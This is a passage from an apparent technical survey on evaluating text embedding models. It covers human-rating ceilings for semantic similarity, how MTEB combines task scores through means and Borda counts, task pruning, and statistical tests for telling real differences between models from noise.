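$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}}$$

With five raters, this ceiling is √(3.5/3.8) = 0.96 if r = 0.7 and 0.88 if r = 0.4. In Frank and Afli's tests, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 0.885 on the STS Benchmark and mxbai-embed-large scored 0.893. A ceiling of 0.96 would leave room for improvement, but at 0.88 the remaining differences between models would be mostly noise.

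Agirre and colleagues' filter suggests that the higher figure is closer for the 2016 data. If r is 0.7, one rater's scores correlate at 0.80 with the average of the other four, which is about the minimum they required. They also preferred pairs on which more raters had chosen the median. This makes the ratings more reliable, but it leaves out many of the pairs whose similarity is debatable, and a user's own texts will include such pairs.

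A single rater in this example has a correlation of 0.80 with the others, so a model at 0.88 would correlate with the consensus better than most individual raters do. The model could do this without understanding sentences better than they do, because averaging removes much of each person's error and a model trained on many ratings can learn to predict the average.

*SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) estimates a ceiling for a related task. Raters read three story summaries and chose which of the last two was more similar to the first, rather than rating similarity on a scale. On 1,237 such triples, their agreement was only 0.33 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The paper estimates that a single rater was right 78% of the time and that the final labels, most of them based on two raters who agreed, were at most 89% accurate, so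 a perfect model would score about 89%. The encoder e5 scored 66.8%, and random guessing would score 50%.

Agreement is low partly because the dataset includes only story triples on which two language models had disagreed. The format also biased raters toward the first story, which they chose in about 58% of cases.

### Easy pairs, hard pairs and ties

A correlation depends on the mix of pairs as well as on the model. Suppose a model has a Pearson correlation of 0.85 on a dataset with a wide range of ratings. If another dataset has half the spread and the model's errors are just as large, the correlation falls to

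$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.5^2+\left(1/0.85^2-1\right)}}\approx 0.63$$

Adding obviously unrelated pairs has the opposite effect. It raises the correlation without any improvement in the model.

In the 2017 Spanish–English data, the best Pearson correlation was 0.83 on translated image captions but 0.34 on machine translations paired with their source sentences. More than half of the machine translations were rated 5 and only 13% were rated below 3, so systems had to detect small errors in sentences that mostly meant the same thing. The narrow range of ratings may not fully explain the low correlation, because these sentences were also longer and only one person rated them.

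To avoid such an imbalance, Agirre and colleagues aimed for up to 42 pairs at each rating level. Their datasets still varied in difficulty. A baseline that only counted shared words had a correlation of 0.83 on machine translations paired with corrected versions, but 0.04 on pairs of questions from online forums. The best system was only about 0.05 to 0.06 ahead of the median one on the three easier datasets, but 0.17 ahead on the question pairs and 0.21 ahead on the answer pairs, so these last two datasets separated the systems better.

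Results also vary with text length. Frank and Afli asked three language models to rate the STS pairs. The models' ratings had an average correlation with human ratings of at least 0.80 for texts under 10 words, but 0.64 for texts of 20 words or more. Long texts may be harder to judge, or their human ratings may be noisier or cover a narrower range.

Ties lower the highest possible Spearman correlation, because cosines are almost never exactly equal while many ratings are. If a share p_j of the pairs has rating j, a model that puts all the groups in the right order scores about

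$$\sqrt{1-\sum_j p_j^3}$$

With six equally common ratings, the highest possible rank correlation is 0.986, so ties hardly matter. For the 2017 machine translations, it is about 0.91, a noticeable loss but far too small to explain a best result of 0.34. Averaged ratings have fewer ties than medians, since the mean of five whole numbers from 0 to 5 can take 26 different values.

### What counts as similar

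The instructions leave raters to decide much of what "similar" means. Cer and colleagues distinguish similarity from relatedness. Night and day, for example, are closely related but not very similar. Wang and colleagues object that the scale requires distinctions most people never make, such as whether two sentences share details or only a topic. They argue that people find it easier to say which of two texts is closer to a third. Hatzel and colleagues later used this format.

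A written definition does not guarantee agreement either. Hatzel and colleagues told their raters to consider the course of action, the outcome and the abstract theme. When the raters marked which of these had influenced a choice, their agreement was close to chance (0.05 to 0.11), partly because they marked the theme almost every time.

Physical quantities avoid the subjectivity of similarity judgements, because the difference between 2 and 7 metres can be calculated. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 encoders on phrases such as "2 meters" and checked whether closer quantities had more similar embeddings. On average, the encoders ordered 68% of the comparisons correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. The best encoder, multilingual-e5-large-instruct, scored 75%. Larger models were not clearly better. Qwen3-Embedding scored 69.4% with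 0.6 billion parameters and 68.8% with 8 billion.

Opitz and Michail found that surface wording strongly influenced similarity scores. Two of the most popular encoders gave "2.5 meters" a higher similarity to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". A linear probe raised the average score on new examples by only 1.5 points, so the cosine is not the main cause of the problem. Bare measurements are unusual inputs, and the result is weak evidence about ordinary sentences, but it suggests that embeddings may be unreliable for matching product sizes or doses.

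Conditional similarity addresses the vagueness by naming the aspect to compare. For example, "A man rides a brown horse" and "A woman rides a black horse" are similar in the type of animal but different in its colour. C-STS, a dataset from 2023, gives each sentence pair two conditions, one chosen to produce a high rating and the other a low one. An encoder that embeds only the sentences gives the same cosine under both conditions, so an encoder for this task needs the condition as an additional input.

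The conditions brought new labelling problems. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement*, checked 300 examples and judged 23% of the original human ratings inaccurate, about a third of them seriously. Given the sample size, the share of inaccurate ratings in the whole training set is probably between 18% and 28%. Some conditions were ambiguous. If the condition is the number of people, one rater may call two and three people similar because the numbers are close, while another may call them different because the numbers are not equal.

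Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the conditions, then averaged each human rating with new ones from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They trained the same type of model on the old and the new data and tested both versions on ratings that people had corrected. The new data raised the Spearman correlation from 68.5 to 73.9. Most of the gain came from the new ratings, since a model trained with the rewritten conditions and the old ratings reached only 69.4. This is good evidence that label errors had lowered the model's performance, although the language models' ratings may introduce shared biases. *PoLi-RL* (2025), which trains with reinforcement learning, has since reached 76.1 on a refined version of the dataset.

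### Scoring summaries

MTEB's summarisation task uses the same correlation to test whether embeddings can be used to judge the quality of machine-written summaries. Each text has several human summaries, and a machine summary's score is its highest cosine similarity to any of them. In the 2022 results of Muennighoff and colleagues, every model scored between 23 and 32 on MTEB's 100-point scale, compared with 54 to 83 on STS. GloVe scored 28.9, more than MPNet (27.5) and not much less than ST5-XXL (30.1), which had the best STS average. Closeness to a human summary therefore seems to be a poor measure of quality. A summary that gets one name or date wrong can still have an embedding very close to that of a correct one.

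## Combining task scores into one ranking

MTEB's leaderboards combine the main metrics of dozens of datasets in three ways: the mean over datasets, the mean over task families and the Borda count. These methods can rank the same models differently because they weight datasets differently and differ in how they account for how much one model outscores another.

### Three summaries

Let s_{m,t} be the score of model m on dataset t, and T the number of datasets. The mean over datasets is

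$$\bar{s}_m=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_{m,t}$$

According to *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026), MTEB calls its average over datasets Mean (Task), and a dataset with several subsets contributes the average of their scores. The weight of a text therefore depends on how contributors grouped the data into datasets and subsets. In MTEB(Multilingual), a set of 182 Bulgarian shop reviews counts as a full dataset, while the French part of a trilingual set of Swiss court judgments counts as a third of one.

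The mean over task families, or Mean (Task Type), first averages within each of the F families and then averages the results. With n_f datasets in family f, it is

$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F}\frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{t\in f}s_{m,t}$$

The Borda count comes from elections. Each dataset is a voter that ranks the models, and with twelve models the first gets 12 points and the last gets 1. For ties, Enevoldsen and colleagues use the tournament version, which gives a model half a point for every model it ties with:

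$$B_m=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1+W_{m,t}+\tfrac12 E_{m,t}\right)$$

Model m gets 1 + W + E/2 points on dataset t, where W is the number of models it beats and E is the number it ties with. If two of twelve models tie for third place, each beats eight models and ties with one, so each gets 1 + 8 + 0.5 = 9.5 points, halfway between the 10 for third place and the 9 for fourth.

### Averaging unlike scales

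Both means treat a point as worth the same on every dataset, even though the metrics differ. Accuracy is the share of correct labels, V-measure is computed from entropies, nDCG@10 depends on how high relevant documents rank, and a Spearman correlation can be negative. Chance levels differ too. On *MTEB-BR* (2026), a benchmark of 22 tasks in Brazilian Portuguese, random embeddings score near zero on retrieval and higher on classification and clustering. Their average over all tasks is 0.18, compared with 0.248 for the weakest of the 93 models.

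Differences between tasks in the spread of scores affect the order of the models, but a high chance level alone doesn't, because it adds about the same amount to every score. In the 2022 results of Muennighoff and colleagues, the models' averages covered a range of 42 points on retrieval, 18 on reranking and 8 on summarisation, so a retrieval dataset had more than twice the influence of a reranking dataset with the same nominal weight. Changing the metric can also change a dataset's influence. For example, a 5-point lead in V-measure became an 8-point lead in adjusted mutual information.

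An evaluator could standardise the scores on each dataset by subtracting the models' mean and dividing by their standard deviation:

$$z_{m,t}=\frac{s_{m,t}-\bar{s}_t}{\sigma_t}$$

This gives every dataset the same spread, even those on which the models hardly differ. The 8-point gap between the best and worst summarisation scores would then count about as much as the 42-point gap on retrieval, even if much of the summarisation gap is noise.

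### A reversal caused by one dataset

Two models from the 2022 table change places when the evaluator switches from one mean to the other. Their scores serve here only as arithmetic, since both models are long out of date. SGPT-5.8B-msmarco is a large model trained for search, and MPNet is a much smaller one trained on varied data. The last two columns show how much each family adds to SGPT's lead:

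| Family | Datasets | SGPT | MPNet | Effect on dataset mean | Effect on family mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 12 | 68.13 | 65.07 | +0.66 | +0.44 |
| Clustering | 11 | 40.35 | 43.69 | −0.66 | −0.48 |
| Pair classification | 3 | 82.00 | 83.04 | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| Reranking | 4 | 56.56 | 59.36 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Retrieval | 15 | 50.25 | 43.81 | +1.73 | +0.92 |
| STS | 10 | 78.10 | 80.28 | −0.39 | −0.31 |
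| Summarisation | 1 | 24.75 | 27.49 | −0.05 | −0.39 |
| Mean over datasets | 56 | 58.81 | 57.78 | +1.03 | |
| Mean over families | 56 | 57.16 | 57.53 | | −0.37 |

MPNet is ahead in five of the seven families, but SGPT has a large lead in retrieval, which supplies 27% of the datasets. Retrieval counts for only 14% of the family mean, which removes most of SGPT's overall lead. The single summarisation dataset, whose weight rises from 1/56 to 1/7, then puts MPNet ahead. Without that dataset, SGPT would still lead narrowly, with a family mean of 62.57 to MPNet's 62.54.

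SGPT ranks third in the table by dataset mean but eighth by family mean. Without the summarisation dataset, it would rank fifth by family mean. That dataset has a lot of influence on the ranking, considering that GloVe's averaged word vectors beat MPNet on it.

The dataset mean has the opposite weakness, because a task family gains weight whenever someone adds a dataset to it. In MTEB(Multilingual), 43 of the 132 datasets are for classification and 5 are for multi-label classification, so these families get 33% and 4% of the weight in the dataset mean but equal weight in the family mean. Neither mean weights families by how often people use embeddings for each purpose.

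### When the Borda count disagrees with the mean

Enevoldsen and colleagues ranked twelve pre-2025 models on MTEB(Multilingual). By Borda count, multilingual-mpnet-base came sixth with 830 points, ahead of multilingual-e5-small in seventh with 784, even though its mean over the datasets was lower (52.0 versus 55.5). Its family mean was also lower (51.1 versus 55.2).

The Borda lead of 46 points over 132 datasets is only about a third of a place per dataset. The lead in the mean was more uneven across task families. MPNet was 4.9 points ahead on pair classification and slightly behind on clustering and multi-label classification. The family means imply that e5-small led in the other five families by about 7 points on average. A likely reason is language coverage. Enevoldsen and colleagues count multilingual-mpnet-base among the models trained mainly on relatively few languages, and such a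 model can do well on many datasets but very badly on those in other languages. A very bad score lowers the mean a great deal, but in a Borda count it has no more effect than any other last place.

A small example shows how this works. Start with models A and B:

| Dataset | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 70 | 69 |
| 2 | 46 | 45 | 44 |
| 3 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| 5 | 50 | 60 | 55 |
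| Mean | 57.6 | 61.0 | 58.4 |
| Borda count, A and B only | 8 | 7 | |
| Borda count, all three | 11 | 12 | 7 |

If model A beats model B by 1 point on three datasets and loses by 10 points on two, A's mean score is 3.4 points lower than B's. A still ranks first by Borda count, which with only two models reduces to the number of datasets won.

Adding model C puts B ahead of A, although neither model's scores have changed. C is worse than B on every dataset, but it comes between B and A on datasets 4 and 5, so B now beats A by two places there instead of one. C comes last on the other three datasets, where A still beats B by one place.

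Developers often release one model in several sizes, and the smaller versions can unintentionally help the largest in this way. A developer could also add weaker variants on purpose. A new model changes the gap between two others by at most one point per dataset, so models that are far apart keep their order, but models with close totals can swap places. Borda totals from two dates are comparable only if they cover the same models. Standardised scores have the same problem, because each new model changes the mean and standard deviation, but the two means don't, because a new model leaves the other models' averages unchanged.

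The Borda count also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which may matter to a user. A model that leads another by 0.1 points ranks one full place higher if no other model scores in between, even though changing the prompt can shift scores by more than that. Where many models have nearly the same score, a lead of half a point might put a model ten places higher.

### The evidence for ranking by votes

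Enevoldsen and colleagues chose the Borda count because *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) had found it more robust than the mean. In one of that paper's examples, with three systems and six tasks, the mean reverses the Borda order because one task with scores from 10 to 15 outweighs five tasks with smaller scores.

They also simulated 20 systems on 20 tasks and reversed the true order on some of the tasks. Ranking by mean score gave an error above 0.75, on a scale where 1 is a completely reversed ranking, once they had reversed two to five tasks, depending on how clearly the systems differed. Their best Borda method reached the same error only after 10 or 11 reversed tasks.

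The simulation differs from MTEB in two ways that weaken its support for MTEB's ranking. Its best method ranks the systems on each test item and then combines those rankings, while MTEB ranks them only by their final score on each dataset. Also, when the simulated systems were hard to tell apart, scores were much more spread out on the corrupted tasks than on the sound ones, which distorts a mean in particular. MTEB's scores have a common upper limit of 100, so no single dataset can dominate to that extent. The simulation does support the general point that a mean, unlike a Borda count, depends on the units of its scores.

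### How MMTEB drops predictable tasks

If two datasets always put the models in the same order, running both costs time and counts the same ability twice. Enevoldsen and colleagues therefore removed tasks whose scores they could predict from the remaining ones:

1. Choose one task and leave out one model.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the other models' scores on this task from their scores on all the other tasks.
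3. Use it to predict the score of the model left out.
4. Repeat until every model has a predicted score on every task.
5. Compute the Spearman correlation between predicted and observed scores for each task, and remove the task that the regression predicted best.
6. Start again with the remaining tasks, until the stopping rule applies.

| Rule | MTEB(eng, v2) | MTEB(Multilingual) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks at the start of the selection | 54 | 343 |
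| Stop when the highest correlation is below | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Keep a task if its mean squared prediction error exceeds | 0.2 standard deviations | 0.5 standard deviations |
| Also keep | The last task in a family | The last task for a language within a family |
| Tasks in the final benchmark | 41 | 132 |

The lower correlation threshold makes the multilingual selection stricter, because the procedure keeps removing tasks until it cannot predict any remaining task with a correlation of 0.8. The automatic procedure left 131 tasks. Speakers of the languages then reviewed these where possible and replaced some by hand.

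The selection used only twelve models. At the start of the multilingual selection, each regression had 342 predictors and eleven models to fit, so infinitely many equations would have fitted perfectly. Testing on the model left out guards against some of this overfitting, but the correlations are still imprecise. By the method from the section on similarity, a Spearman correlation of 0.8 over twelve models has a 95% interval of about 0.33 to 0.95. Chance may therefore have partly determined which of two similar tasks was kept.

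### Agreement between the English versions

Replacing the tasks with faster variants hardly changed the order of the models (the correlation with version 1 was 0.97), but after the selection the correlation fell to 0.90. With twelve models, a correlation of 0.90 can mean that six move two places and another four move one. The 95% interval for this correlation runs from about 0.60 to 0.98.

Some of the disagreement between the two versions is intentional. Three small English models did worse on version 2, and Enevoldsen and colleagues suspect this is because they had trained on MS MARCO and Natural Questions, which version 2 leaves out. A higher correlation with version 1 would have preserved that advantage, so not all of the gap between 0.90 and a perfect correlation is lost accuracy.

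### What goes missing with correlated tasks

The twelve models' averages on MTEB(Multilingual) run from 41.4 to 63.2, and, as with the faster clustering protocol, a high correlation over such a wide range can hide large differences between two good models. Suppose the scores on a dropped task have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the predictions have a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with them. The part that the other tasks cannot explain then has a standard deviation of

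$$10\sqrt{1-0.95^2}\approx 3.1$$

points. For the difference between two models it is 4.4 points, more than enough to reverse the order of close competitors.

Keeping correlated tasks also reduces noise. If two datasets measure the same ability and each score has an independent error of 1 point, their average has an error of 0.71 points, and dropping one dataset raises the error back to 1 point. The correlation may not last either. A legal dataset whose scores were predictable from other tasks for 2024 models could become informative again once developers start to train on legal texts, but a benchmark that had dropped it would miss the change.

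Keeping every dataset gives near-duplicates extra weight in both the Borda count and the mean. Muennighoff and colleagues found that FEVER and ClimateFEVER, two of the original retrieval datasets, use the same collection of documents. The multilingual benchmark still has some overlap after selection. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, 2026) grouped datasets whose scores correlated above 0.9. Five of the benchmark's nine English clustering datasets fell into one group: two versions of an arXiv task, one each from bioRxiv and medRxiv, and one about cities in Wikipedia. A model that happens to suit this group has an advantage on more than half of the English clustering score.

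A benchmark could keep correlated datasets and give each group a single vote, which would preserve the noise reduction without the double counting. This would take more computing time, and saving time was one reason for the selection.

### Uneven coverage and missing results

Most languages have few datasets to average over. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues counted 1,037 languages in the benchmark data, of which 798 had a single dataset, usually for bitext mining. English had 67 datasets, French 25 and Hindi 19. German, Hindi and Spanish had one clustering dataset each, so their "clustering average" is the score on that dataset.

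Choosing between the dataset mean and the family mean is especially awkward for small benchmarks. MTEB(Indic) has 23 datasets in seven families. Thirteen are classification datasets, which get 57% of the weight in the dataset mean. Four families have only one dataset each, and those four datasets get 57% of the weight in the family mean.

Missing scores can also distort a ranking. Suppose a model scores 80 on STS, 60 on classification and 40 on retrieval. Its mean is 60, but it rises to 70 if nobody runs the retrieval task. Counting the missing score as zero would give 47, which is just as misleading. A fair comparison can use only the tasks that all the models have completed, or rank only models with complete results. Enevoldsen and colleagues took the first approach when they left instruction retrieval out of their mean across task families because few models supported it. In instruction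 retrieval, a query comes with detailed instructions about what counts as relevant.

In *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues fill in missing results with ranks instead of scores. They consider all the complete rankings compatible with the known results, then apply a Borda count. As a simplified example, suppose model A beats model B on a task and model M has no score. M could be first, second or third. If these are equally likely and the places earn 3, 2 and 1 points, A averages 2.67 points, M 2 and B 1.33.

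This method uses all the available results, but it places a model in the middle of the ranking for any task it skipped. A strong model therefore loses points by skipping a task, while a weak one gains them. Developers who run their own evaluations could exploit this by leaving out the tasks on which their models do worst, so a public leaderboard using this method would still need rules on which tasks are compulsory.

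### Other ways to aggregate

Colombo and colleagues regard the Borda count as an approximation to the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that disagrees with the datasets on the fewest pairs of models. In the three-model example above, the order A-B-C conflicts with the datasets' rankings four times, B-A-C five times and B-C-A six times, so the Kemeny consensus keeps A first even after C is added. It also always puts a model first if that model beats every other model on a majority of datasets, which the Borda count doesn't. However, the time needed to compute it can grow very fast with the number of models, and an added model can still change the order of two others in some cases. By Arrow's theorem, this is true of any rule based only on rankings, unless the rule can contradict an order on which all datasets agree or always follows a single dataset.

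Other methods take account of margins without treating all points as equal. PROMETHEE II, a method from decision analysis, compares every pair of models on every dataset. In its simplest form, with equal weights, any lead counts as a full win, which produces the same order as the Borda count. Another form gives partial credit for a lead of d points:

$$P(d)=1-e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

With σ = 2, a 1-point lead counts as 0.12 and a 10-point lead as almost exactly 1. A's three narrow wins over B then total 0.35 and B's two clear wins total 2, so B ranks first. This fits the intuition that tiny leads shouldn't count for much, but someone has to choose σ, and that choice can change the ranking.

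Gjorgjevikj and colleagues compared 15 schemes, combining each of five such methods with three ways of weighting the datasets. They used leaderboard results from December 2025 for open models that had not been trained on the data. On French, German and Spanish classification, every scheme's ranking had a correlation of at least 0.93 with MTEB's own. Correlations were lower on English clustering (0.45 to 0.72, depending on the scheme) and French retrieval (0.72 to 0.92).

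Agreement was lowest for English, but the aggregation method can't be the only reason. English has just one multi-label dataset, so the schemes had nothing to combine for that task, and the correlation was still only 0.57. The baseline MTEB ranking probably covers other languages too, in which case the English figures partly reflect how a model's rank changes with language. Differences between schemes on the same data are better evidence about aggregation.

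The choice of method matters less for a model that does well almost everywhere. In the same study, llama-embed-nemotron-8b was the only model among the most consistent performers in all five languages. On *MTEB-BR*, gemini-embedding-001 came first by plain mean, standardised scores, Borda count and a mean weighted towards datasets that separate the models well. However, it kept first place in only 66% of resampled sets of tasks.

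Some leaderboards let readers choose how task scores are combined. Hakari Bench, for example, sorts by Borda score by default but also shows two kinds of mean. Users who know what the embeddings are for can also set the task weights themselves. If only retrieval and clustering matter, SGPT beats MPNet in the 2022 table whenever retrieval gets more than 34% of the weight, so a company that mainly groups customer reviews and seldom searches them would choose MPNet.

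## Telling a real difference between two models from noise

If model A averages 66.4 and model B 65.9, A may be better, or its lead may be due to chance in the test queries, the random draws or the benchmark's choice of datasets. An evaluator can estimate the effect of chance by recomputing the difference on resampled data, and what to resample depends on the claim being tested.

### Sources of variation

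| Source | How to measure it | Claim it matters for |
|---|---|---|
| Test items (queries, texts or pairs) | Resample the items within a dataset | A is better on texts like those in this dataset |
| Training draws and random seeds | Repeat the task with other draws and seeds | The lead does not depend on one lucky run |
| Choice of datasets | Resample whole datasets | A is better on tasks of this kind |
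| Training of the encoder | Train several versions of each model | A's training method is better |

Few benchmark studies can measure the last source of noise, variation between training runs. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026), which tests a way to improve search in page images, notes that measuring it would require independently trained versions of the encoders, which are not public. A user choosing between two released models doesn't need those versions.

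As with the few-shot draws in classification, fixing the seed makes a run repeatable but doesn't reduce the uncertainty. *MTEB-BR* ran one classification task with three seeds for two models and got identical scores each time, probably because the task code kept drawing the same training texts with its own fixed seed. This shows that the software is deterministic, but not that the choice of training texts has no effect. For clustering, the same benchmark uses ten different k-means seeds, and the spread of the resulting scores does measure the effect of the random starting centres.

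### Two models on one dataset

Some queries are hard for every encoder and some are easy. If the evaluator compares the models query by query, much of this shared difficulty cancels out. The procedure is as follows:

1. Score both models on the same n items and save the score for each item.
2. Compute the difference dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ for every item, and the mean difference.
3. Draw n items at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and compute the mean difference on this resample.
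4. Repeat step 3 about 10,000 times and sort the results. The values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% are the ends of a 95% interval.

In the paired bootstrap, both models must be scored on the same resampled items, because separate draws would bring back the variation in item difficulty that pairing removes. If there are several runs with different seeds, the evaluator can average them within each resample, as *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) does. For a metric that isn't an average over items, such as a Spearman correlation or average precision, the evaluator recomputes the whole metric for both models on each resample and takes the difference.

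Suppose a dataset has 300 queries, and each model's nDCG@10 has a standard deviation of 0.4 between queries. If the evaluator ignores the pairing, the margin of error of the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.4^2}{300}+\frac{0.4^2}{300}}\approx 0.064$$

or 6.4 points. If the differences have a standard deviation of only 0.25, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.8 between the two models' scores, the paired margin is

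$$1.96\cdot\frac{0.25}{\sqrt{300}}\approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 points. A lead of 4 points is then clear in the paired comparison (1.2 to 6.8) but not in the unpaired one (−2.4 to 10.4). To bring the margin down to 1 point would take about 2,400 queries with pairing and 12,300 without.

If A's true lead were exactly equal to the 2.8-point margin, the observed lead would fall below the margin about half the time, and the test would miss the difference. The true lead would have to be about 4 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A result that isn't significant is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good.

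A permutation test uses the same differences to compute a p-value, the probability of a lead at least this large if the models were equally good. In that case, which model scored higher on each query would be random, so the evaluator flips the sign of each difference with probability one half and recomputes the mean. After 10,000 rounds, the p-value is the share of means at least as far from zero as the observed one. For the 4-point lead, it would be about 0.006. The permutation test and the bootstrap usually agree, but the bootstrap also gives the plausible size of the lead, which matters more to someone choosing a model.

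Comparing the models' separate intervals is a poor substitute for a paired test. In the example, each model's score has a margin of 4.5 points, so the intervals around 52 and 56 overlap widely, even though the paired test finds a difference. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a comparison of language models, uses paired tests for this reason. It also reports the opposite case, in which the separate intervals don't overlap but the paired test finds no difference. This can't happen with ordinary symmetric intervals on the same items, because the standard error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two standard errors. Overlap is inconclusive, but a clear gap between ordinary symmetric intervals is good evidence of a real difference.

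With enough queries, very small differences become statistically significant. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* compared two ways of searching with the same encoder on 12,590 queries. With the smaller of its two encoders, one method scored 0.83 points higher than the other on nDCG@5, with an interval of 0.67 to 0.99. This difference is almost certainly real on queries like these, but few users would notice it.

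### From one dataset to many

On *MTEB-BR*, gemini-embedding-001 has a lead of 1.2 points over KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B in the average over 22 tasks. Whether that lead is real depends on the claim:

- **Better on these 22 datasets.** The evaluator keeps the datasets fixed and resamples the items within each. If every dataset had the paired standard error of the 300-query example, 1.4 points, the average would have a standard error of 1.4/√22 = 0.3 and a margin of 0.6. The lead would be real.
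- **Better on average on tasks of this kind.** The evaluator resamples the datasets. In the published scores, the difference between the two models has a standard deviation of 5.0 points across tasks, so the margin is about 1.96 · 5.0/√22 = 2.1 points. The lead could easily be due to the choice of tasks.
- **Better on one new task.** The difference on a single task could lie about 10 points either side of the average. KaLM already wins on 7 of the 22 tasks.

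Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, similarly distinguish a model's rank on an observed task from its rank on a new one. In their simulations, rank intervals for a new task kept the same width when more tasks were added. Adding datasets makes the average more precise but doesn't make the models' results on the next dataset less varied.

A bootstrap over datasets works like the one over items, but it resamples the differences between the two models on each dataset. It already includes most of the item noise, because every observed difference contains some. When *MTEB-BR* checked this by resampling queries as well as tasks, the intervals of the top models barely changed. The method assumes that the datasets are a random sample of the tasks the user cares about, but contributors choose datasets that are available and have a suitable licence, so the interval is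 a rough guide.

A lead's consistency matters as much as its size. Voyage-context-4 is also 1.2 points ahead of voyage-3-large on *MTEB-BR*, but the differences across tasks have a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, and the newer model wins on 19 of 22 tasks. The bootstrap gives a p-value of about 0.001 for this pair and 0.25 for Gemini and KaLM. Two models from one company probably have similar strengths, so their comparison is more precise.

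The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is an alternative that depends less on a few extreme datasets. Suppose A's leads over B on six datasets are 4, 3, 2, 1.5, 1 and −0.5 points. The evaluator ranks the leads by absolute size, from 1 (smallest) to 6 (largest), and adds up the ranks of the negative leads, which gives 1 here. If the models were equally good, each of the 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs would be equally likely. Two combinations give a sum of 1 or less, and two more are equally extreme in B's favour, so the p-value is 4/64, or about 0.06. The result just misses significance at the 5% level, even though A won on five of the six datasets, including all those with large differences.

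With five datasets, the p-value is 2/32 = 0.06 even if one model wins on all five. The pair classification and reranking families of MTEB(eng, v1) have only three and four datasets, so no result in either can be significant by this test. On the 22 tasks of *MTEB-BR*, the test gives a p-value of about 0.18 for Gemini against KaLM and 0.004 for the two Voyage models, which agrees with the bootstrap. But the test ranks the differences by size, which assumes that a point of V-measure is comparable with a point of nDCG.

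### Meta-analysis on BEIR

Kamalloo, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Resources for Brewing BEIR*, consider a test on BEIR's plain average meaningless, because the datasets differ so much in size and labelling. They use a random-effects meta-analysis, a method from medicine for combining studies. It estimates the difference d_t on each dataset t with its sampling variance v_t, and then the variance τ² of the true differences between datasets. The combined estimate is a weighted mean:

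$$\hat{d}=\frac{\sum_t w_t d_t}{\sum_t w_t},\qquad w_t=\frac{1}{v_t+\tau^2}$$

A dataset with few queries has a large v_t and gets less weight. Kamalloo and colleagues compared a hybrid search system with its two components, the encoder Contriever and the word-weighting model SPLADE. All three systems predate 2025, so the results here only illustrate the method. The interval for the hybrid's advantage over SPLADE is 2 to 3 points on Quora, which has 10,000 queries, and −5 to 4 points on TREC-COVID, which has 50. TREC-COVID gets less than a third of Quora's weight.

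The hybrid was significantly better overall than both of its components, Contriever and SPLADE. Individually, it was significantly better than Contriever on 16 of the 29 datasets and than SPLADE on 14. On the biomedical dataset BioASQ, its interval lay entirely below SPLADE's score, so a model that wins overall can still clearly lose on a particular user's data.

### Why related datasets overstate the evidence

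BEIR has 18 datasets, but the analysis has 29 cases because it counts the 12 forums of CQADupStack separately. These forums all belong to one Stack Exchange collection of duplicate questions. Together they get about 43% of the weight, compared with one eighteenth, or about 6%, in BEIR's usual average.

This can change the conclusion. With equal weights, the published differences between the hybrid and SPLADE give these intervals:

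| Unit | Number | Mean lead of the hybrid | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every forum counts separately | 29 | 1.3 points | 0.6 to 2.1 |
| CQADupStack counts once | 18 | 0.9 points | −0.2 to 1.9 |

The hybrid does well on nearly all the forums, so counting them separately raises its average lead and narrows the interval. If the claim is about search in general, the second row is the fairer summary, and there the lead is no longer quite statistically significant.

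If the differences on n related datasets have a correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth about as much as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Twelve datasets with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.8. Two versions of the same corpus, such as paper titles with and without abstracts, may have a correlation of 0.9 and count as 1.05, so the second adds almost nothing.

The same problem arises with languages and repeated runs. *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (2025) compared two encoders for African languages with a bootstrap that treats each language within a task as one observation. If a dataset consists of translations of the same sentences, a sentence that one encoder handles badly can lower its score in every language. Frank and Afli used six paraphrased versions of each of nine datasets, which gives 54 differences for each pair of models. They also averaged the six runs for each dataset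 and applied a Wilcoxon test to the nine resulting differences, which is the right number of observations for a claim about new tasks.

When several tasks use versions of the same corpus, an evaluator can resample them as a group, so that they enter or leave a resample together. The 22 tasks of *MTEB-BR* come from 17 corpora. Dropping four overlapping tasks hardly changed the order of the models (a Kendall correlation of 0.97), but counting the 17 corpora as the independent units, instead of the 22 tasks, would make the confidence intervals about 14% wider.

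### Many comparisons and the luck of the winner

At a significance level of 5%, one in twenty comparisons between equally good models comes out significant by chance. Ten models form 45 pairs, so we would expect about two false positives if all ten were equally good. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.05/45 ≈ 0.0011. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next smallest with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

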